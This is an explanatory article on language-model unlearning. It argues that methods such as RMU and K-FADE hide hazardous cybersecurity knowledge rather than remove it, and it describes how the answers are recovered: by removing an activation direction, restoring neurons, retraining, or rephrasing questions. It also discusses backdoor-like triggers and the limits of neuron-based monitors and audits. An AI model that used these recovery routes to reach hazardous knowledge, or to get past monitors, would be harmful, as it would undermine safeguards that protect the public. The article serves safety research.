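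凤凰网 mentions no control of this kind, and it reports how many models scored above half but not how far above. A model at 55% and a model at 90% would both count toward the 14, although the first could be mostly guessing and the second almost certainly isn't. The result is therefore good evidence that letter scores exaggerate forgetting, but weaker evidence of how much each model still knows.

Interfering with the neurons behind a fact can change which answer a model prefers, as when the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. In the 14 unlearned models, the preferred answer mostly stayed the same, as one would expect if unlearning had left most of the facts intact. However, the first result comes from a handful of general-knowledge facts and the second from a large set of computer security questions.

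Recognizing an answer is also different from being able to use it. Text scoring supplies the correct answer and tests only whether the model finds it more probable than three others. Someone looking for help with an attack wouldn't have that list. In the firewall example, the correct text had a probability of 0.06, so the model would usually have written something else. An attack also takes many steps, and the model would have to recall the right facts unprompted and combine them. A model could therefore rank the correct answer first on nearly every question and still be of little practical use to an attacker.

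How reassuring this is depends on who controls the model. If a company runs it on its own servers, users can only send prompts, and hiding the knowledge well may be enough. But anyone can keep training an open-weight model, so knowledge that the model only recognizes today may become usable later. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only making information hard enough to reach. They prefer removal because it is difficult to tell how hard is enough, and past estimates have been too optimistic.

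### The other nine

The nine remaining models did not rank the correct answer first on most of the questions, but some of them probably still hold the facts.

The K-FADE and CUT models ranked the correct answer first on only 32% to 47% of the questions, so they are presumably among the nine. That range is close to the 37% expected from a model that has lost only hazardous knowledge, which on its own would suggest that both methods worked. But when Shone and Dunlap removed a single direction from these models' activations, the share rose to between 72% and 84%. Removing a direction cannot have taught the models anything, and a single direction cannot hold the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, so whatever the models used to rank the answers must already have been in their weights.

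This doesn't entirely rule out clues in the wording. If unlearning disrupts everything a model does with text about hacking, it would also disrupt the model's ability to detect that one option is more carefully written, and removing the direction would restore that ability too. But the test would have to be very badly written for such clues to be enough for 84%.

Text scoring can therefore show that a model has kept a fact, but not that it has lost one. The same is true of other ways of looking inside a model. Deeb and Roger note that probes trained on RMU models don't reach high accuracy, even though people can still jailbreak those models.

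### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger studied the question without looking inside the model. They took facts that a model had supposedly forgotten, retrained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. The facts had to be independent, so that learning one would not help the model predict another. If the model did well on the facts left out of the retraining, it must have retained them.

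They mainly used Llama 3 8B and tried three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly and other text well. The facts came from the years of major 20th-century events, the exam questions in MMLU, and a version of WMDP without the questions that tested skills or overlapped with one another.

Their measure, the recovery rate, is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for all three methods and all three sources, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. On the historical dates, accuracy after retraining stayed high even when they applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

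The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much the unlearned model recovered, because it includes correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% after retraining. A recovery rate of 88% then means that the unlearned model scores about 53%. With four options per question, a model that knew nothing would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 42%. Measured from that baseline, the unlearned model still recovers most of the difference between guessing and the original model's score, about 79%.

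Deeb and Roger also checked that their method could find knowledge they knew was present. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the birthdays dropped to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought it back to 83% on the others. A model that had never seen the birthdays got no higher than 31.2% after retraining, so the retraining itself did not reveal the other birthdays.

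In one case, facts did seem to disappear. When Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, though it stayed high for RMU. A model may learn facts more superficially from a short round of fine-tuning than from pretraining, which would make them easier to erase. Deeb and Roger used only one such dataset, but they warn that researchers who test unlearning on newly taught facts may overestimate how well it works on facts from pretraining.

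If the method fails to recover facts, that doesn't prove they were removed, because each fact might be hidden in a different place, and revealing some would then not reveal the rest. The method also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts. This is a significant limitation for WMDP-cyber, since hacking is largely a skill.

### Asking the model differently

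A study by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft left the models as they were and changed only the questions. Microsoft Research described it on November 30, 2026, in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, a week after Shone and Dunlap's posts. The underlying paper is Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*

The researchers taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct about 200 fictitious authors and used four methods to make it forget two of them. Three of the methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on the standard measure, which compares the model with one that never learned about those two. The researchers also asked 40 questions about the two authors in eight styles and had a second model judge whether each reply gave the information away. The judge found that replies did so in 72.8% to 84.3% of cases, depending on the method, compared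 with 87.5% before any unlearning.

The gap between those rates is small, but the rates themselves are uncertain. A person checked ten of the replies and found that the judge was right about seven. In two of the other three, it had counted an invented answer as a leak. One reply gave the occupations as architect and journalist instead of florist and game developer, and still received a high score. Some questions were also easy to guess, such as whether an author was male. Running the same test on a model that had never learned about the authors would show how much of the 72.8% to 84.3% comes from such errors and guesses.

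Multiple-choice questions revealed the least, with rates between 45% and 70%, compared with 77.5% to 82.5% for direct questions. Gupta and colleagues suggest that restricted answer formats may make recovery harder. If so, researchers usually test unlearning in a format that makes it look unusually successful, which bears directly on the letter scores.

The style of question isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers asked the models plain questions in seven other languages, only 2.95% of the replies counted as leaks. They used a different measure for this test, based on word overlap, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

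RMU had the highest leak rate of the four methods, 84.3%. It was also, under the name CUT, one of the two methods that looked successful in Shone and Dunlap's text scoring until they removed one direction. Its recovery rate was high on every dataset that Deeb and Roger tried. The three groups used different models and facts, so a quirk of one test is unlikely to explain all three results.

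## How unlearning methods lower test scores

To see how unlearning hides knowledge, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in the unlearned checkpoints and the original models. They report two mechanisms. In one, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger and activates neurons that disrupt the rest of the computation. In the other, the model works out the answer in its middle layers, and neurons near the output then suppress it. Both result from training and, as 凤凰网 points out, the models are not deliberately hiding what they know.

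### A backdoor that makes the model fail

In this kind of backdoor, the trigger is the subject of cybersecurity itself. When the model reads a question about firewalls, certain neurons respond to the topic and add a large signal, unrelated to the question, to the residual stream. The later layers receive the question mixed with this signal, so the model can't work out the answer. 凤凰网 compares this to someone scribbling on your scratch paper while you solve a problem. On a history question, those neurons stay inactive and the model answers as before.

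The methods that look most successful under letter scoring seem to work this way. K-FADE and CUT almost certainly do, since they have low letter scores and produce gibberish on texts about hacking.

CUT, also known as RMU, deliberately disturbs the model's activations on text about hacking. It trains the model to move these activations along one fixed vector while keeping its activations on other text close to their old values.

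K-FADE has no such vector built in, but its mathematics leads to something similar. Each step changes the weights so as to raise the model's error on the unwanted text as much as possible, while keeping the change in its predictions on ordinary text below a limit. The best small step is

δ ∝ G⁻¹∇L

Here ∇L gives the rate at which the error on the unwanted text rises with each weight, and G measures how sensitive the predictions on ordinary text are to the weights. If two weights have equal values in ∇L, but G is 100 for one and 1 for the other, K-FADE changes the first by a hundredth as much as the second. Neurons whose gates open on hacking text and stay shut elsewhere should therefore change the most, because they hold most of the weights that matter for hacking text but barely affect ordinary text.

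The settings in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* are consistent with this explanation. For the WMDP test, the researchers changed only neurons in layers 3 to 6 of the 32-layer model Zephyr-7B. They trained each neuron's input weights u and output vector w, but not its gate weights g. K-FADE therefore works largely through gates that pretraining had already tuned to the topic, and changes what the neurons add when those gates open. The weights in the other 28 layers, and any facts they held, stayed the same.

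*Watch the Weights* (2025) gives another reason to compare unlearning with backdoors. It describes a monitor that tracks a model's activity along the directions that fine-tuning changed most. Across 13 models with backdoors, the monitor flagged between 44% and 100% of replies to prompts containing the trigger. It also flagged 91% of questions about content that a model had unlearned.

### Why the effect reaches new questions

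The text that WMDP supplies for unlearning is separate from its test questions, so a method has to work on facts that may not appear in its training text. It is hard to see how training on that text could erase such a fact. If a thousand articles about malware don't include the name of a certain program's author, nothing in them indicates which weights hold that name.

A trigger can work even if the articles don't contain the answer to a test question, because the articles and the question share a topic, and the model has had neurons for that topic since pretraining. Once those neurons disturb the computation, the model will fail on nearly any question about hacking. Shone and Dunlap make the same connection, writing that unlearning that generalizes appears to work through backdoor-like mechanisms.

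*The WMDP Benchmark* had earlier reported a test of CUT on 122 biosecurity questions that were too sensitive to publish. In the two models tested, accuracy on these private questions fell about as far as on the public ones. The paper takes this as a sign that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. They may well be, but a trigger that responds to biology would produce the same drop without erasing any knowledge.

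A trigger based on topic will also block both harmless and dangerous questions about computer security, and it may react to related subjects. The K-FADE researchers found that another method, ELM, noticeably lowered a model's programming performance. When given a simple C program, the model replied with non sequiturs. A trigger that reacts to code would explain this, but a real loss of programming ability would produce the same replies.

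### Suppressing a finished answer

Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR lead to suppression near the output. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the model less likely to predict the next token of the unwanted text. It has no natural stopping point, and too many steps can ruin the whole model.

NPO, short for negative preference optimization, adapts a kind of training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It treats the unwanted text as the worse answer and supplies no better one. Compared with gradient ascent, it multiplies each correction by

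2r^β / (1 + r^β)

where r is the current probability of a passage divided by its probability in the original model, and β is a setting, often 0.1. At the start r is 1, and so is the multiplier. Once each token of a 100-token passage has become 20% less likely, r is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the multiplier is about 0.19. Training therefore eases off on passages that the model already finds improbable, which makes a collapse less likely.

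SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and averages over the tokens of a passage, so that long passages don't distort the training. TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model to get the knowledge back, and adjusts the weights so that these attempts fail.

In models trained with these four methods, the answer seems to emerge partway through the layers and then get suppressed just before the output, according to ifeng.com (凤凰网). The cause is a group of neurons that were already active on all kinds of text. Unlearning makes their activations 3 to 50 times higher, and up to hundreds of times higher in TAR.

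Such neurons are an easy target for training. A neuron near the output affects the next token's scores almost directly, and one that is always active affects every token. The model therefore needs no new way of recognizing the topic. The size of the increase in activation matters because the model rescales the residual stream before using it. If a neuron normally adds a push 1% as long as the stream, a fiftyfold increase makes the push half as long as the stream. By the earlier steering formula, this shrinks everything else to 89% of its usual size. At 300 times the normal activation, the push would be three times as long as the stream, and everything else would shrink to 32%.

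This may also explain why a model can still pick the right answer in text scoring when its letter score falls. The letters A to D are the same four tokens in every question, so a constant push that favors "A" could outweigh a weakened signal for the right letter each time, and a model that always picks A scores about 25%. The answer texts differ from question to question, so the same push would help the right answer about as often as it hurt it.

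If these neurons were that active on every input, the model's ordinary answers would presumably get worse too. A method of this kind can avoid this only if the increase in activity is mostly limited to the unwanted topic, or if later layers learn to compensate.

### How the answers return

Shone and Dunlap tested these explanations by reversing parts of the change. They removed a single direction from the K-FADE and CUT models. This direction was the overall shift that unlearning causes in the model's internal signal on cybersecurity text, and removing it brought the correct answer back to first place on 72% to 84% of the questions.

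Removing one direction was enough, which also shows how the methods had hidden the facts. Shone and Dunlap removed the same direction for every question, as one would expect if the methods had created a trigger that reacts to the topic. Erasing hundreds of separate facts should instead have left hundreds of different changes, each affecting its own question. The result is not very surprising for CUT, because its training aims at one fixed vector. It is more informative for K-FADE, because nothing in its training required a single shared direction.

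The 16% to 28% of answers that were not recovered may have been lucky guesses rather than facts the model lost. About two in five correct answers from a model like Zephyr-7B, which scores 44.7% before unlearning, are lucky guesses, and a small leftover disturbance could easily change them.

In other tests, Shone and Dunlap returned individual neurons to their state before unlearning. According to 凤凰网, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons was enough in several checkpoints to make some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Since a single ordinary fact usually depends on dozens of neurons or more, these few are unlikely to contain many facts about hacking. They more plausibly control whether the model can use facts stored elsewhere.

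This evidence is a little weaker than the evidence from removing the shared shift, because restoring a neuron might add information to the model, which removing the shift does not do. If the restored value comes from the original model while it works on the same question, it could carry part of the answer. A late-layer neuron that promotes the word "firewall" is an obvious example. Restoring the neuron to its average level, which is the same for every question, would avoid this problem.

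Neither experiment is much of an attack, because restoring neurons requires the original model, and anyone who has that model already has the knowledge. A model could also recover its ranking and still write poor advice. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss this.

### How widely "hidden, not removed" applies

The description fits K-FADE and CUT best, because many of the answers returned. It also fits gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR reasonably well, since a model can't suppress an answer that it never computed. The evidence for these four is less complete, because an answer that appears in the middle layers on some questions may be missing on others, and restoring neurons brought back only some of the answers. Shone and Dunlap therefore limit their conclusion to most of the methods they tested.

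K-FADE's developers promised something close to "hidden". They call their goal on WMDP "output suppression", meaning the model should become less likely to produce the unwanted text. They treat imitating a model that never saw the text as a separate goal.

Test scores alone can't tell suppression from removal. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered Zephyr-7B's score without changing its weights at all, by redirecting its activations while it ran. Its results are very close to those of methods that retrain the model:

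| method | changes the weights | WMDP-cyber, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-FADE | yes | 44.7 → 27.7 | 58.4 → 57.2 |
| RMU | yes | 44.7 → 27.1 | 58.4 → 57.5 |
| ELM | yes | 44.7 → 27.3 | 58.4 → 56.7 |
| activation redirection | no | 43.1 → 26.5 | 58.9 → 58.1 |

Activation redirection doesn't change the weights, so all the knowledge must still be in them. Yet the score falls almost to the level of guessing, while general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, barely changes.

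### Who can change the weights

Suppression may be enough for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but users can still ask for the knowledge in other ways, as Gupta and colleagues did. A trigger works only when it detects the topic, so its protection depends on how well training covered the ways people might raise that topic. Companies would be wise to keep their refusals and classifiers as well.

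Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, which changes the weights without handing them over. The K-FADE researchers count this as a threat even to closed models, because further training can undo unlearning. Their answer is to save the difference that unlearning made and add it again after the customer's training:

θ_new = θ_fine-tuned + (θ_unlearned − θ_original)

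In their experiments, this often restored the suppression, and it worked better with K-FADE's update than with other methods' updates. The company can repeat it with little compute after every round of fine-tuning. Nobody can make people who download an open-weight model do the same, so developers of such models need the knowledge to be absent.

### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

The simplest way to make sure of that is to leave dangerous text out of pretraining. Deeb and Roger considered this impractical in 2024, but more recent results are more promising. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filtered individual tokens, so one dangerous passage did not mean discarding an otherwise harmless document. The researchers conclude that this can shape a model's capabilities at large scale and at reasonable cost. The filtering did not harm the model's alignment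 or require perfect labels for dangerous text.

However, a filtered model has one fixed set of abilities. A vaccine laboratory may need the virology knowledge that a developer wants to keep from everyone else, and training a second frontier model for the laboratory would be extremely expensive. In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues published *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, which proposes a method called GRAM to address this problem. They did the work at AE Studio, a technology company, in collaboration with Anthropic.

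GRAM adds a module, a small group of extra neurons, to every MLP layer for each dangerous subject. During training on virology text, the model predicts the next token using both its general weights and the virology module. This text mostly updates the module, and the general weights often stay frozen. On ordinary text, the general weights are updated as usual, sometimes with a random module switched on so that the model learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module or keep it for trusted users.

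Ordinary pretraining lets unrelated facts share neurons, as the John neuron shows. GRAM discourages this sharing during training. If the general weights stay frozen on every passage that states a fact, that fact has almost no way to influence them. Deleting the module then nearly meets Deeb and Roger's definition of removal.

Roland and colleagues tested this on models with 800 million parameters, using virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the training text. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject. They then fine-tuned the models on malicious data, as an attacker would. GRAM and data filtering both resisted this well, but models treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after pretraining, recovered almost to the level of a model trained on everything. They conclude that MaxEnt suppresses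 abilities without removing them. This agrees with Shone and Dunlap's finding, but the evidence comes from a different method and a test that doesn't involve examining individual neurons.

One training run with four modules gives 16 possible models, since each module can be on or off. GRAM also isolated the dangerous subjects better than filtering did when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, because unlabeled virology text still tended to train the virology module. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues had earlier developed a related way of confining knowledge to part of a model in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), and Roland and colleagues cite that work as showing the same advantage when labels are scarce.

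GRAM doesn't help with models that already exist, and it hasn't been shown to work on large ones. The biggest model in these experiments had 5 billion parameters. The gap between having a module and lacking it widened with model size, but only on a scale that adjusts for training compute. In absolute terms, larger models were still better than smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to lack. The tests also measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could help someone do. Anthropic writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so.

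Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may overlap too much with general knowledge for either filtering or GRAM to separate them. Cybersecurity looks like a hard case, because finding a flaw in a program to exploit it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it. A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge itself or learn it from documents. In a discussion of Roland and colleagues' work on the forum LessWrong, someone replied to this objection that an attacker would still be worse off, since feeding a model millions of tokens of virology takes far more compute than using a model that already knows it.

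## Whether neurons stay readable in larger models

Shone and Dunlap ran their safety tests on open-weight models, and their most detailed examples come from a model with 8 billion parameters. The most capable models are closed and probably much larger. Neurons could become less useful in larger models if each one gets harder to describe, or if each stays clear but too many matter for a single output for people to read them all. So far there is more evidence of the second problem.

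### How few neurons a behavior needs

Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons behind one grammatical choice in Llama 3.1 8B, such as whether "are" or "is" comes after "The parents". They wanted a circuit, a small set of a model's parts that produces a behavior almost by itself. To test a circuit, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb. The score is

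faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the model's preference, its score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. The three versions are the model with only the circuit working normally, the model with every neuron set to its average, and the unchanged model. If their preferences are 3.6, 0 and 4, the faithfulness is 0.9. Arora and colleagues also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages, which should make the preference disappear.

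They chose the neurons by comparing pairs of sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent". For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two sentences by the rate at which the model's preference changes with that activation. They calculated this rate in a simplified version of the model that holds the nonlinear steps, such as the SiLU gate, fixed at their values on that sentence.

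The researchers ranked the neurons on 300 pairs and tested the top ones on 40 others. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, roughly the same as the number of SAE features needed. Earlier comparisons had favored SAEs partly because researchers used the MLP's output, the 4,096 numbers it adds to the residual stream, instead of its hidden units' activations. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

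However, choosing between two verb forms is a tiny part of what a model does. The neurons outside the circuit also kept their average activations, so they still supplied whatever the test sentences had in common. The 200 neurons therefore explain why the model picks "are" over "is", but not how it writes a sentence. Arora and colleagues found supporting evidence in two Gemma 2 models, but the larger has only 9 billion parameters.

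### Was superposition the wrong explanation?

If networks have to pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons to save space, individual neurons should be hard to interpret at any model size where space is short. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that this explanation was wrong for InceptionV1, the image model that had helped convince the field that it was right. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the neurons look harder to interpret than they were. Ordinary architectural improvements made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data.

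Cammarata also reexamined the two best-known examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both. In the other example, the network seemed to spread a car feature into several unrelated dog neurons to store it for later use. Cammarata found that no later neuron reads that combination.

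Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but these did not mix unrelated concepts. In larger versions, they separated into neurons for specific cars. This is good evidence against superposition in that network. However, language models have to represent far more varied material than image models, so they might still run short of space.

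For language models, Cammarata's evidence is less complete. He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately and calls each one a "pole". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and about 7% have two related functions. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure used.

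Much of this depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that also activates, more weakly, on other voyages and steam engines. Someone who ignores the weak activations would count one job, while someone who includes them might count two or three. Some of the neuron's activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat". His tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. The John neuron in Llama likewise makes sense only when someone looks at what it adds.

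Other researchers are less convinced that the old problem has gone away. In *NeuronScope* (January 2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues still treated widespread polysemanticity as a fundamental difficulty for reading neurons. They had several AI agents work on each neuron's explanation, because methods that describe a neuron in a single pass struggle when it responds to several concepts. *Media Monitor* reports that after Cammarata's essay appeared, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Even if superposition is the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, it could still explain some neurons in language models.

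### Switching off nine activations in ten

Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but the published measurements come from a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, published them in November 2026 in a technical companion to the essay. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The model therefore uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters on any one token.

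The researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neuron activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. If the loss rose from 2 to 2.058, for example, the model would give the correct next token about 6% less probability on average.

An average like this can hide damage to rare behaviors. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on the weak activations, and switching them off raises the loss on that token by 10, enough to ruin the prediction. The average loss would go up by only 0.01, or 0.5%. A backdoor that appears on one prompt in a million would not visibly change the average. Low loss therefore shows that the strong activations are enough for most ordinary text, but they may not be enough for the cases safety researchers care about most.

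Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, and then tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using these in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that could be repaired.
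- The agents wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. The description "Texas" is enough to tell a passage about Dallas from one about cooking, even if the neuron responds only to Texan cities. An agent choosing between several neurons for related topics needs finer distinctions. The specially written passages are more convincing, since a vague description would be unlikely to produce a stronger response than billions of tokens of existing text.

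These results are also best for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range of values. Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. This suits detectors, which usually look for strong activations.

### A smaller share of a larger number

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether this sparsity holds across model sizes. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token if the loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. The models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixtures of experts.

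In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold from the smallest Gemma 3 to the largest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000:

| family | parameters | growth in parameters | neurons needed per token | growth in neurons needed |
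|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The number needed grew with the parameter count in every family, but more slowly. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024), an older study of versions of Meta's OPT model with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, also found many idle neurons. In some early layers of the 66-billion-parameter version, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text.

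These counts fit Cammarata's idea that neurons become more specific as a network grows. If one neuron for cars turns into twenty for particular kinds of car, each is easier to describe, but the larger model could still be harder to understand because there are more neurons to read.

There are already too many neurons for a person to read practically. At ten seconds per neuron, it would take about 39 hours, or a working week, to read the 14,000 needed to account for one output token in the smallest Gemma 3. The 286,000 in the largest would take nearly 800 hours, or about 20 working weeks. An agent reads much faster, but if each description is 20 tokens long, it would still have to process 5.7 million tokens for one output token in the largest model.

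The agent wouldn't have to start over with each new token, because many of the same neurons would come up again. The largest Gemma 3 has about 1.3 million neurons, and describing each one once is feasible. The *Neuron Persona Library* collected 1.9 million replies from Qwen3-8B by pushing its neurons one at a time, so work on this scale is already within reach of a small project. But a catalog of descriptions would not explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons combine on a given token.

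The 286,000 figure may also overstate how many neurons an investigator needs. The test keeps the strongest activations, whether or not they matter for the prediction, so a better selection method might need fewer. It also sets the rest to zero, while Arora and colleagues left theirs at average values, and it covers the prediction of any next token rather than a choice between two verbs. These differences help explain why the count is 200 by one measure and more than 100,000 by another, and a narrow task may still depend on few neurons in a large model.

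Mixture-of-experts models complicate the comparison further. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also has a shared expert, which runs on every token, and they left all its neurons on. inneratom-ai found that, counting these, they had kept about 18% of the model's active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%, which is still low.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, which matters if they are used in a detector. If it sends an expert mostly legal text, for example, that expert's neurons will respond to few other topics because they rarely receive any. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It has not yet run this check on the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much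 less on which token is being processed.

### Readable parts and complex behavior

Even a complete set of good descriptions might not explain what a model is doing. Arora and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their method found 257 influential neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital".

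Steering showed that these groups affected the model's answers. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. On most of their 50 questions, changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Only the group for the general idea of a state failed to change the model's top answer.

But the tidy account covers 23 of the 257 neurons, or 9%, and a person had to choose them. The connections between neurons are even harder to read. In the grammar task, Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for better descriptions and a principled way to group neurons. If a circuit is this hard to interpret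 for a question about Dallas, it will be harder for behavior such as deceiving a user, which develops over many tokens and may have no single right answer to measure.

*ADAG* (2026) is an attempt to automate this work. One language model describes the text that activates a group of neurons, and another describes the words the group promotes or suppresses. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) applies a similar approach to Gemma-2-2B, with separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations. It limits each circuit to the 150 most influential neurons to keep the task manageable. This makes the circuit easier to read, but someone looking for a rare or well-hidden behavior can't assume that the top 150 neurons include everything important.

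Some critics of Cammarata's essay made a broader version of this objection. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who had commented on an early version of Arora and colleagues' paper, called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that the field can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside a leading model. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The disagreement is therefore more about how much it helps to have neurons with clear meanings than about whether many exist.

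The choice of test text matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, points out that a good theory should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations. It suggests testing neurons on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. An explanation should also tell you more about the model's behavior than you could learn by reading the prompt. This standard is demanding but sensible for safety work, where the inputs that cause trouble are often unlike ordinary text.

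### Which safety tasks need the most reading

Steering depends least on reading the whole model, because an experimenter needs only one neuron that pushes the model's behavior in the right direction, and can check a neuron by steering with it. A larger model has more candidate neurons, but finding the best one takes longer.

A detector also needs only a few neurons, but it could miss more if those neurons are more specific. A small model might have one neuron that responds to scams in general, while a larger one might have separate neurons for fake invoices, fake job offers and fake delivery notices. A detector that left one out would miss that kind of scam. More specific neurons should also cause fewer false alarms, so a detector for a larger model may need more neurons without being less accurate overall.

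The unlearning work depends only partly on readable neurons. Experimenters can score the full text of an answer without looking at neurons, and they can remove a direction from a model's activations without knowing what each neuron means. Reading neurons mattered more for working out how unlearning hides an answer. Proving that a model has lost a fact would be much harder, because any unexamined neuron might help store it.

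Auditing a fine-tuned model is the task that depends most on readable neurons, because the auditor has to infer an unknown behavior from the neurons that changed. Neuron readings helped in the blind audit, but in a much larger model the behavior might involve many thousands of neurons. Even with an accurate description of each one, the auditor could fail to see what they do together.
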